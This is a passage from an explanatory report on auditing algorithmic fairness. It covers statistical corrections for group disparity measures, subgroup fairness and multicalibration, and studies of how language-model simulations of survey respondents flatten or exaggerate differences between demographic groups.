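Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the usual summaries of differences between groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest rates, tend to overstate those differences, especially when some groups are small. They propose measuring the variance of the groups' rates and subtracting the part that chance would produce, with a further correction when estimating the uncertainty. On a widely used income dataset, disparities that were significant by the usual measures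 were no longer significant after the correction. They also warn that removing small groups to avoid the problem may further marginalize the people in them.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily researchers can make this mistake. The study gave four language models invented profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients. Each profile had six versions that differed only in the name, which suggested a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. For each profile, the researchers calculated the spread, meaning the highest of the six scores minus the lowest.

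Language models can give different scores to identical profiles, so the team needed to know how much of the spread was noise. In an early draft, they compared the spread with the difference between two runs of the same profile. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity.

But the highest and lowest of six numbers are usually further apart than two numbers are, even if all of them are random. If you roll two dice, they differ by 1.9 on average. If you roll six, the highest and lowest differ by 4.1. Morla and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for scores that follow a normal distribution, when the groups don't differ at all:

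| Number of groups | Average spread, divided by the average difference between two runs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.73 |

Nearly all of the apparent disparity in the draft could therefore have come from comparing six numbers with two. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If each answer independently has a 10 percent chance of being yes, two answers will differ 18 percent of the time, but six will include both a yes and a no 47 percent of the time. New York's impact ratios have a related weakness because they compare each category's selection rate with the highest one, which may be high partly by luck.

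The correction compares the spread across six names with the spread expected from six runs of the same profile under one name. The team also shuffled the group labels among each profile's six scores 10,000 times to see whether average scores differed more between the real groups than between randomly labeled ones. This check can detect a small but consistent preference that comparing spreads would miss.

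The checks gave different results across the study's 7,909 decisions. In two tests, the spread was wider than noise would explain, but the groups had no consistent order. In four hiring tests, the spread was not unusually wide, but the order was consistent, and names suggesting White men got the lowest scores. This effect was small, at most about a third of the typical variation between runs. Four tests were significant with the team's chosen correction for multiple testing, six under the wording of its original plan, and three with a stricter method. Three of the four models came from one company, so the correction is more useful than the measured preferences.

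### Too many groups to list

These methods require a list of groups, but a complete list can be far longer than the 560 groups in the New York example. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups for a hypothetical European audit covering gender, ethnicity, nationality and three yes-or-no attributes, but not age. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) uses a California census dataset in which 12 attributes define about 56 million groups. The dataset has only 138,554 people, or about one for every 400 groups.

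Checking only a few broad groups can miss harms, as the rent-subsidy example showed. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) imagine a more extreme case, in which Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of the population. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it looks fair when checked by race or by sex alone. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party.

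To prevent it, they require a system to be fair to a very large collection of subgroups at once. For every group in the collection,

group's share of the population × gap ≤ tolerance,

where the gap is the difference between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate, ignoring the sign. An auditor can apply the same condition to false positive rates by using only the people whose true answer is no.

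### What the size weight does

Multiplying by the group's share has a large effect on who gets protection. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01:

| Group's share | Gap | Share × gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 points | 0.006 | Passes |
| 50% | 3 points | 0.015 | Fails |

In a population of 100,000, the first group gets 600 fewer acceptances than it would at the overall rate, and the second gets 1,500 fewer. The condition depends on the number of missing acceptances, regardless of how concentrated they are. The same dilution makes an overall error rate insensitive to a minority.

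Kearns and colleagues include the weight because nobody can reliably estimate the rate for a tiny group. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) still uses a similar weight to stop tiny groups from dominating the result. Without some allowance for size, no system that gives yes-or-no answers could pass. If the overall acceptance rate is 50 percent, a group of one person has a gap of 50 points whether that person is accepted or rejected.

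Himmelreich and colleagues object that weighting a gap by the group's share of the population lowers the standard of fairness for the people who may need protection most. A group one-tenth the size of another can have ten times the gap and still pass. At a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the population has no protection, because even the largest possible gap, 100 percentage points, would pass.

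They also point out that the weight can discourage companies from collecting data on a group, since a company could pass by leaving the group out. Suppose a model is right about 85 percent of people overall but only 15 percent of one group. If the group makes up 1 percent of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007 and the model passes. If the company collects enough data to raise the group's share to 20 percent, and the model's accuracy stays the same, the weighted gap becomes 0.14 and the model fails.

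The objection is convincing, because the weight reduces small groups' gaps by more than statistical uncertainty requires. In a dataset of 10,000 people with an overall acceptance rate of 70 percent, the smaller group in the table would have 100 members and a gap about 13 times the typical chance error. The larger group's acceptance rate would differ from everyone else's by about 6.5 times the typical chance error. Both gaps are clearly real, but the evidence is stronger for the smaller group's gap, which passes the test. When Ferrara and colleagues plotted the weighted gaps for their two datasets, no single tolerance separated the statistically significant gaps from the others.

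A better audit excludes only groups too small to test, then reports the unweighted gap and its margin of error for the rest. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) similarly focuses on subgroups that are large enough, and adds every group defined by a single attribute.

Those broad groups are necessary because small groups can each pass the test even when the larger group they form fails it. Suppose a population is divided into 100 groups of equal size. Fifty consist of women and have a 40 percent acceptance rate, and fifty consist of men and have a 60 percent rate. Each group has a weighted gap of 0.001, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. But women as a whole have a weighted gap of 0.05, five times the limit.

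### Searching as a learning problem

With 56 million possible groups, an auditor needs a way to find the worst-treated ones without testing each in turn. Kearns and colleagues showed that this is essentially the same problem as training a model to make predictions. The auditor can proceed as follows:

1. List every person's protected attributes, such as race and sex, next to the system's decision about that person.
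2. Train a second model to predict the decision from those attributes alone.
3. Compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the more common decision.
4. If the second model does better, look at the rule it uses. The people for whom it predicts a rejection, or those for whom it predicts an acceptance, are a group that the system treats differently.

In the gerrymandering example, always guessing "yes" is right half the time. The rule "no for Black women, yes for everyone else" is right for 75 percent of people, because it is wrong only about white men. Black women make up a quarter of the population and have a gap of 50 points, so their weighted gap is 0.125. The rule improves accuracy by 0.25, twice the weighted gap.

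This relationship holds for any group when half of all decisions are favorable, so the group with the largest weighted gap gives the most accurate rule. The relationship also explains why weighting by size is convenient for a search. Accuracy is the share of people a rule is right about, and a rule about a large group can be right about more people.

The connection with learning limits what an efficient audit can guarantee. In real data, no rule predicts every decision perfectly, and finding the best imperfect rule of a given kind is called agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can always do this, even for rules that only combine yes-or-no attributes. Kearns and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to auditing, so as the number of attributes grows, any efficient search will miss a badly treated group in some datasets.

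That result is about the worst possible data, and real data may be much easier. Companies routinely train useful models on problems that are just as hard in theory, using methods such as logistic regression and boosting, which combines many simple models into a stronger one. The same methods can search for badly treated groups. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search a dataset about communities and crime for groups defined by 18 protected attributes.

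The choice of learner matters, though. In the gerrymandering example, a linear regression on race and sex would find nothing unless it included a term for their combination, because neither attribute alone is related to the decision. A decision tree that considers both attributes together can find the pattern.

A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of fairness. Němeček and colleagues compared the Kearns team's published tool, GerryFair, with mixed-integer optimization, a slower method that can prove it has found the best answer. They searched five census datasets for the groups whose actual outcomes, such as having a high income, differed most from the average. When both methods searched for the same kind of group, the optimizer consistently found notably larger weighted gaps, and it could outperform GerryFair even when limited to five minutes. An audit using GerryFair might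 therefore miss a worse-treated group and wrongly suggest that a system is fair.

The optimizer could prove that it had found the worst group only when groups were defined by simple combinations of attributes. Such groups are also easier to act on. An agency can respond to a finding about "women over 60 who were born abroad," but it may struggle to interpret a group defined by a weighted sum of 12 attributes.

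### Checking what a search finds

A search through millions of groups will find one that looks badly treated, even if only by chance. The auditor should therefore split the data at random, search one half, and test the groups found there on the other half. With 20,000 past decisions, an auditor could search 10,000, write down the ten worst-looking groups, and test only those ten on the rest. The correction for multiple tests then has to cover ten tests instead of millions.

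Splitting the data leaves fewer people from a small group in each half. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population would have about 100 members in the second half. If its acceptance rate were 50 percent, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, even before the correction.

Kearns and colleagues show that searching many groups doesn't always require an enormous dataset. There are 2<sup>*d*</sup> combinations of *d* yes-or-no attributes, but the number of people needed for a given precision grows only in proportion to *d*. Going from 10 to 20 attributes multiplies the combinations by about 1,000 but only doubles the data required.

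However, that guarantee applies to the weighted gap. Suppose the data are sufficient to estimate every weighted gap to within 0.005. The gap itself is then accurate to within 1 percentage point for a group that makes up half the population, but could be off by 50 points for a group that makes up 1 percent. Kim and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the size of the smallest group they protect, and they conclude that it's impossible to guarantee fairness to every subgroup with limited data.

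### Multicalibration

The searches described so far look for differences in decisions. Some systems instead give each person a score, such as the estimated chance of repaying a loan. An auditor can check whether those scores are accurate for many groups at once.

A calibrated score can combine groups with very different chances, as the first section explained. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes how this can hurt qualified people. A lender might make little effort to learn about a poor community and give everyone in it the same low score.

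Suppose the community has 1,000 borrowers. Of the 300 with steady incomes, 80 percent repay, and of the other 700, 20 percent do. The average repayment rate is 38 percent, so a lender that gives everyone a score of 0.38 is calibrated for the community as a whole. But if it lends only to people with scores above 0.6, the 300 borrowers with steady incomes get no loans.

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, for every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap and don't have to be defined by attributes such as race or sex. If one of the groups is people in this community with steady incomes, a score of 0.38 for them is no longer acceptable.

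Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give a method for correcting the scores. It looks for a group and a range of scores where the average outcome differs from the average score, shifts those scores to remove the difference, and repeats until it finds no large difference. In the lending example, it could raise the scores of people with steady incomes to 0.80. The remaining scores of 0.38 would then be too high, so it would lower them to 0.20. Each large correction makes the scores more accurate overall, as measured by average squared error, so the process must eventually stop.

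Finding the next group to correct is also a learning problem, as hard in the worst case as searching for unfair decisions. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta does it with ordinary decision trees. Meta's engineers specify attributes, such as age and country, but don't have to name any groups. The trees receive each person's attributes and current score and learn where the scores are too high or too low. The method then corrects the scores, and repeats this until further rounds no longer improve predictions on data it has set aside.

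Meta has used this method on hundreds of models. In live tests, it did significantly better on 24 of 27 models than Platt scaling, a simpler correction that adjusts scores without regard to groups. It also reduced calibration error, by a standard measure, for 86 percent of more than 120 models. Tax and colleagues show that the method is practical, but these figures are averages over each model's users and don't measure how much the smallest groups benefited.

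Researchers have begun to apply multicalibration to language models. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) studies scores that estimate whether a model's answer contains a fabrication. If medical questions are one of the groups, the scores should be right on average for those questions as well as for questions in general. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies Meta's method to language models that judge other models' answers. An answer's length can affect the verdict, but this effect depends on how two answers compare, so testing fixed groups of questions could easily miss it.

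A common measure of multicalibration error also multiplies each group's error by the group's share of the population, so a 30-point error for 1 percent of people counts as only 0.3 points. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also divides each group's weighted error by that share and reports the worst result. This makes harm to a small group visible, but the auditor again has to check that the result isn't due to chance.

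Accurate scores also don't guarantee a fair outcome. If one group repays loans less often because employers discriminate against its members, a multicalibrated model will accurately predict the lower repayment rate, and the lender may still reject most of the group. If the records are wrong, for example because a lender was quicker to report missed payments in some neighborhoods, the model will learn those errors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say they address unfairness that arises while a model learns from data, and leave aside bias already in the data.

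### Why no system can be fair to every subset

A requirement of fairness for every possible subset of people would fail any model that makes mistakes, however fairly it treated everyone. The people a model gets wrong always form a subset, and the error rate in that subset is 100 percent.

Suppose 1,000 borrowers each have a 20 percent chance of default, and a model correctly gives them all a score of 0.2. About 200 will default. Someone could later treat those 200 people as a group and claim that the model badly underestimated their risk, but nothing known beforehand distinguished them from the other 800.

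The reverse complaint is harder to judge. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who finds a set of people who did better than a model predicted. The model may have underestimated their chances, or they may have been lucky. The researchers count this as a fault in the model only if someone could have identified the group efficiently from the data available at the time, for example with a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. Allowing more complicated rules protects more groups but requires more data to distinguish real patterns from luck.

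An auditor can use the same idea to test a complaint. If the complaint is about "rural women over 65," the auditor can find next year's applicants who fit that description and check whether the system treats them badly too. The auditor can't do this with a list of the people whom the system got wrong last year, because there is no way to tell which new applicants belong on it. Those people may still have a legitimate complaint, especially if they share a disadvantage that the agency never recorded, but no search of the agency's data can reveal that disadvantage.

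## Checking simulated people group by group

An auditor can test hiring software by comparing how it treats different groups. Simulated survey respondents require a different test, because real groups often hold different opinions and a good simulation should reproduce those differences. So the auditor compares the opinions of each group's simulated members with those of its real members.

### Mean, spread and membership

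For each question, the auditor can make these comparisons in order:

1. Mean: subtract the group's real average answer from its simulated average. Keep the sign, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they did in the earlier example where a simulation got total support exactly right.
2. Spread: divide the standard deviation of the simulated members' answers by that of the real members' answers. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the group's average. A result of 0.5 means that simulated members differ from one another half as much as real ones do, which is flattening.
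3. Membership share: calculate how much of the variation in everyone's answers lies between groups, once for the simulation and once for the real survey. If the simulation has the higher share, group membership predicts answers more strongly than it does among real people, which is over-determination.

The formula for the last of these is

membership share = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

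This measure, called eta-squared, is 0 when all groups have the same average answer, and 1 when groups differ but everyone within a group gives the same answer.

The membership share is measured across the whole population, so a small group barely affects it. Suppose a group's average differs from everyone else's by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, the standard deviation within each group is 1, and a simulation exaggerates the difference to 1 point. The membership share rises from 1 to 20 percent if the group makes up half the population, but only from 0.08 to 1.9 percent if it makes up 2 percent. To detect caricatures of small groups, an auditor should calculate the share as if all groups were the same size, or compare the difference in averages directly.

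### Why simulations fail some groups

A model can learn how a population answers on average without learning how its groups differ. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, tested this with four questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They used up to 687 groups defined by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and six open models. The median accuracy of the simulated groups was 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a predictor that gave every group the survey's average answers did at least as well in 157 of 164 tests.

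The researchers also checked whether groups that were alike in the survey were alike in the simulation. The median correlation was only 0.06. Chance may explain part of this, because splitting a survey into so many groups probably leaves some with few people, and even a perfect simulation couldn't reproduce accidental differences. Still, the models' accuracy came mostly from being close to the average.

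An experiment in the same study suggests how this happens. The researchers trained models further on Mexico's overall answers to other survey questions. The models' answers moved closer to the Mexican average, but their combined score for representing groups within Mexico fell slightly. The same training with German data moved answers away from the German average. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with two open models and 42 questions from the European Social Survey, covering 30 countries. A model's answers may reflect differences between countries but not those between rural and urban people within a country.

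Training text also has little coverage of some groups. The review *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that models may predict answers less accurately, and with less variation, for historically disadvantaged groups, older people and others underrepresented on the internet. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) cites a study of Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

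Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that even plentiful text about a group may come from outsiders. Online text rarely identifies its author's race or disability. A sighted person may well have written the phrase "a blind person", so a model that answers as a blind person may repeat what others say about blind people.

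Wang and colleagues also argue that the usual training method discourages variety by favoring the most common answer. During training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the word that actually came next.

But the scoring rule alone doesn't require flattening. If 70 percent of people say yes, a model gets the best average score by giving "yes" a probability of 70 percent, not 100. Other factors could reduce the variety. The text may not distinguish between kinds of people within a group, so the model learns one blend for all of them. Post-training may steer the model toward a preferred answer. Or a researcher may ask for the most likely answer, which makes a 70 percent majority look unanimous.

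### Outsiders' portraits

Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States to test whether models sound like members of a group or like outsiders. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender together, age, and disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models then answered from the perspective of each identity. All four models are from 2023 and now long out of date.

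Participants and models answered in their own words. The researchers used six measures, based on wording, meaning and ratings, to see whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or the imitators'. With four models, that gave 24 comparisons per question. The table shows how many found the model significantly closer to the imitators, for the identities where this happened most:

| Identity | What it is like to be this person in America | Two political questions |
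|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Generation Z | No majority | 27 of 48 |
| Woman | No majority | 26 of 48 |

The results don't follow a simple split between majorities and minorities. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention being White, so most text that mentions it comes from others. Outsiders often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase something positively, the researchers found no such effect, because identity made little difference to the answers.

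When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border." An outsider might portray the person this way, treating the disability as the source of an opinion that may have nothing to do with it.

Replacing "Black man" or "Black woman" with a distinctive name, such as Darnell Pierre, usually brought the models' answers closer to those of group members. This supports the researchers' explanation, since names accompany people's writing more often than identity labels do. However, the 24 comparisons are not independent, because they measure the same few sets of answers in different ways. They also show only which of two sets of human answers a model was closer to, and it could be far from both.

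The evidence for flattening was more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than people did, on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five rating categories in 100 replies. When the models answered as non-binary people, they often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Real participants gave more complicated answers. One mentioned misconceptions about who "qualifies" as non-binary, and another used both "he" and "they." On three of the four measures, raising GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, turned its text into nonsense before it became as varied as people's answers.

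Models may portray some groups with less variety than others. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, had GPT-3.5 write thousands of short stories, biographies and other texts about Americans of different races and genders. They scored how similar the texts about each group were to one another. Average similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher for African and Asian Americans than for White Americans, and 0.18 standard deviations higher for Hispanic Americans. The difference between women and men was tiny. The study had no human-written texts for comparison, so it doesn't show how much variety the model's texts should have had.

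### Newer models

Lam and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.4, from March 2026, could simulate the answers of 2,012 people in Singapore to 27 questions about immigration and ethics. They gave the model 14 facts about each person and simulated that person 30 times. The simulated averages were moderately accurate, with a typical error of about 0.4 standard deviations. But the simulated answers varied much less than the real ones, with a standard deviation only 23 to 24 percent as large.

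On eight questions, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. One was whether it is justifiable to claim government benefits dishonestly, rated from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Real answers had a mean of 2.51 and a standard deviation of 2.20, while all the simulated people answered 1. On homosexuality, by contrast, the simulation retained 66 to 70 percent of the real spread. The researchers suggest that the model recognized this as a current controversy in Singapore. An auditor should therefore report the spread for each question.

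These figures describe the whole sample, but total variation includes variation within groups. So simulated answers must also vary far too little within the typical group, unless group differences explain most of the variation among real people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) likewise reports that answers varied too little in three other datasets.

Group averages can also be wrong. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, simulated about 8,000 people with each of two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and EXAONE, from the Korean company LG. They compared the simulated people's use of eight digital services with a national survey, in 14 groups defined by sex and age. For an average service, the errors for the most overestimated and most underestimated groups differed by about 50 percentage points with Gemini and 35 with EXAONE. Excluding teenagers,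 who were all 19 in the simulation but 10 to 19 in the survey, the differences were 40 and 31 points.

Gemini seemed to reproduce the stereotype that digital services are for the young, underestimating streaming video use among people in their sixties by 64 points. Yet across all eight services, Gemini's average error was smallest for people aged 70 and over, at 11.5 points, compared with 20.5 for people in their forties. EXAONE, by contrast, overestimated social media use among women aged 70 and over by 42 points. An auditor who checked only the group most likely to face a stereotype, or only one of the models, would have missed much of this.

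Some errors may come from how a question is worded. The Korean survey called short videos a streaming service, a term that suggests Netflix more than TikTok. When Kim and Cho named TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels instead, the share of Gemini's simulated people who said they watched short videos rose from 32 to 77 percent. No real respondents saw the new wording, so the experiment doesn't show how much their answers would have changed. But an auditor who finds a large error should try rephrasing the question before blaming a stereotype.

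A simulation can also produce a realistic spread of answers through randomness rather than differences between the simulated people. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested for this by asking the same people the same questions twice. Real people asked ten days apart moved to the opposite side of the scale in 8.1 percent of cases. With common methods for adding variety, such as a higher temperature, longer backstories or an instruction to hold mixed views, people simulated by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B did so in 15 to 18 percent of cases. An auditor should therefore question each simulated person at least twice before treating the spread as realistic.

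### Good totals and exaggerated groups

Chen and colleagues, cited earlier on how businesses use simulated people, ran the most direct test of over-determination. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers US attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries. They tested two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and two open Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Newer models have since replaced all four.

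Each model received a person's demographic profile and either gave one answer or stated a probability for every option. The researchers compared the results with a demographic lookup table, which finds real people with similar attributes and returns their most common answer. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half.

| Result | US attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
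|---|---|---|
| Distance from real totals, asking for probabilities | 0.011–0.023 | 0.037–0.046 |
| Distance from real totals, asking for one answer | 0.056–0.090 | 0.23–0.38 |
| Individuals predicted correctly by lookup table | 59% | 39% |
| Individuals predicted correctly by models | 50–59% | 17–28% |

The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions of answers, to 1. The table leaves out the smaller Llama model's distance for values in 63 countries because 85 percent of its replies were unusable. When the models gave probabilities, they matched the US totals closely. But no model predicted individuals better than the lookup table, and all of them did much worse than it on the international questions.

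Chen and colleagues' stereotyping index is the share of variation in simulated answers that group membership explains, minus the share it explains in real answers. The index was positive for nearly every combination of question and group. In the US survey, political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in real people's attitudes toward gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent in the models' simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the real figure was about 1.5 percent and the simulated one was as high as 67 percent. The larger Claude model had a higher median index than the smaller one in both surveys.

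A model could produce good totals and ordinary accuracy while stereotyping people to an extreme degree. Suppose 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B support a policy, and the groups are the same size. Group membership then explains 4 percent of the variation in support. If a model uses these figures to give each person the most likely answer for their group, it will make everyone in A a supporter and everyone in B an opponent. Total support will be exactly right at 50 percent, and the model will be right about 60 percent of people, the same as a lookup table of each group's majority answer. But group membership will explain all of the variation in the model's answers, compared with 4 percent among real people.

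A better simulation would draw answers at the real rates, but it would be right about only 52 percent of people. Accuracy is therefore a poor goal for someone who wants to represent a group's range of opinion. Chen and colleagues partly address this by also scoring the probabilities the models gave. The models still did worse than the lookup table, because they gave less probability to the answers people had chosen. Asking for probabilities didn't remove the stereotyping either.

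The smaller values of the index deserve some caution because the researchers measured the models' answers for about 100 respondents per question, but used the full surveys for real people. With 100 respondents in seven political categories, politics would appear to explain about 6 percent of the variation even if it had no effect, because the categories' averages differ by chance. Chance may therefore account for part of the median index for US questions, which ranged from about 3 to 10 percentage points, but it can't explain a jump from 1.5 to 67 percent.

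Chen and colleagues then tested what would happen if a company used the simulation to find the group that felt most strongly about an issue. With one answer per person, Sonnet 4.6 would have picked the wrong group in 50 percent of US cases and 72 percent of international ones. A wrong pick matters little when the real groups are almost tied, but the simulation could also make a small difference look large. In 28 percent of the international cases, the real groups differed by no more than 10 points while the simulated ones differed by at least 25. On whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for people, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while simulated ones differed by 74.

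### Flattened and exaggerated at once

Flattening can mean erasing the differences between groups or reducing the differences within them. Chen and colleagues present over-determination as the opposite of flattening, which is true in the first sense. In the second sense, flattening can cause over-determination.

For example, two groups of equal size might have means of 2.9 and 3.1 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. Each mean lies 0.1 from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance within groups is 1² = 1, so the membership share of the total variance is 0.01 / 1.01, or about 1 percent. If a simulation gets both means right but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.2, the variance within groups falls to 0.04 and the membership share rises to 0.01 / 0.05, or 20 percent. Membership predicts answers better in the simulation because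 answers vary less within each group, even though the gap between the means is unchanged.

If the simulation also doubles the gap, the share rises to 50 percent. Doubling the gap without flattening would raise it only to about 4 percent. With flattening alone, a company can still learn which group likes a product more and by how much, but it will underestimate disagreement within each group. An inflated gap makes the group averages wrong too.

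Bang and colleagues measured both faults in 2026 models, using questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The table divides each simulated figure by the figure for real Americans, so 1 means a match:

| Model | Gap between Democrats and Republicans | Spread within parties | Party's membership share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
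| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

Qwen kept most of the spread, so its exaggeration came mainly from the wider gap. For Google's Gemma, the wider gap and the lost spread contributed about equally. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest of these models, had the worst result on every measure. It answered all the questions for each person at once, which may have made its answers follow the party line more closely. This survey recruited people from an online labor market, but Qwen and Gemma showed the same faults on a nationally representative survey.

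Models can understate differences between groups as well as exaggerate them. When da Silva and colleagues tested models without extra training, the differences were too small in 43 of 52 cases and too large in nine. Over-determination can occur even when the gap is too small. In the example above, if the simulation halved the gap and shrank the standard deviation to 0.2, the membership share would still rise from 1 to about 6 percent. Da Silva and colleagues also warn that the method of collecting answers affects whether a model seems to compress or exaggerate differences.

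At the other extreme, a model may almost ignore the description of the person. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity changed one model's answers by less than 2 percent of their error. Attributes related to race had the weakest effect. A simulation like this can misrepresent every group that differs from the average, even with a membership share close to zero.

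The wording of the task may determine which fault appears. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two tasks on GPT-4o mini and a Llama model. When the models answered directly as a person, a classifier could rarely guess that person's group from the answers, except on personality. When the models predicted what members of a group would say, the classifier could guess the group more than 90 percent of the time on several topics. Chen and colleagues' single-answer prompt also asked for a prediction, while Wang and colleagues told models to speak from an identity's perspective. An audit should use the same prompt as the product or study it checks.

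### Unequal fidelity across 50 identities

An auditor may also want to know whether a simulation is less faithful for some groups than for others. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, by Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, compared 193 human annotators with five open models in a study of stereotypes about 50 intersectional identity groups. The models rated historically marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than the people did, and rated White, cisgender, heterosexual men more positively.

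The researchers measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that ratings would have to move for the models' distribution to match the humans'. The mean distance was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32 found within the human ratings. The researchers also calculated a Fidelity Parity Ratio, which compares fidelity between subgroups, and judged it by the four-fifths threshold from employment law. All five models fell below the threshold for disability, race, nationality, language and socioeconomic status.

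This study is about how people see these groups, so it doesn't show whether a model can answer as their members would. Auditors also need to see the errors behind a parity ratio, because a model that was equally wrong about every group would have a perfect ratio, while one with errors of only 0.05 for one group and 0.08 for another could fail.

### Where simulations do better

Argyle and colleagues hoped that a single model could supply the attitudes of many groups and their intersections, such as Black immigrants or female Republicans. Some later results support a more limited version of that hope. Chen and colleagues' US totals were close to the real ones, and *Item-Mean Surrogates* notes that a study estimating only a population average doesn't need to reproduce every person. The same paper describes a method that gives models narrative backstories and produces opinion distributions closer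 to real ones than standard prompts do.

More information about each person can make the errors less unequal across groups. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes simulated people based on interviews. Their accuracy differed less between political, racial and gender groups than when the simulations used only demographic descriptions, although the variation within some groups could still be wrong. This approach requires interviewing real people first, which reduces the savings that make simulation attractive. Bang and colleagues avoid interviews by giving each simulated person a lasting set of disagreements with their party. The method made the relationships between answers more realistic without making the simulated people inconsistent, but relied on real survey results for each party.

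Simulated people may also help test whether a message has any effect. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), models rated the accuracy of political headlines, with or without AI feedback on the headlines' credibility. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results and how different factors combined. They were less reliable about the size of an effect and how much it varied between groups, so a message that works in simulation still needs testing on the groups it is meant for.

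Minority opinions are especially hard to simulate. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that simulated people performed poorly on rare and idiosyncratic answers. An average can hide this failure, as in the earlier example of a simulated group that had the right mean but was missing the 20 strong opponents.

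## Checking simulated people as individuals

A simulation can match every group on every question and still contain nobody who resembles some of the real respondents. Suppose a survey asks 100 older rural women whether the government should spend more on health care and whether it should admit fewer immigrants. Half say yes to each question. The table compares the women with two simulations of them:

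| More health spending? | Fewer immigrants? | Real women | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Yes | No | 40 | 50 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 40 | 50 | 25 |
| No | No | 10 | 0 | 25 |

In both simulations, half of the women say yes to each question, so the marginal distributions are right and both simulations would pass a group-by-group check of averages and spread. But simulation A contains nobody who wants both policies or neither, although a fifth of the real women do. A political party that relied on simulation A would conclude that such voters don't exist. Simulation B includes them, but their share is two and a half times the real one.

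With two questions, an auditor could catch both errors by checking how strongly the answers are correlated. With more questions, this check can fail too. Suppose a survey has three yes-or-no questions, and all eight combinations of answers are equally common among real people. A simulation that produces only the four combinations with no yeses or exactly two, in equal numbers, would match the real answer frequencies for every question and every pair of questions, yet half of the real people would have no match. To find them, the auditor has to compare answer profiles, meaning each respondent's full set of answers.

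### Distance to the nearest simulated person

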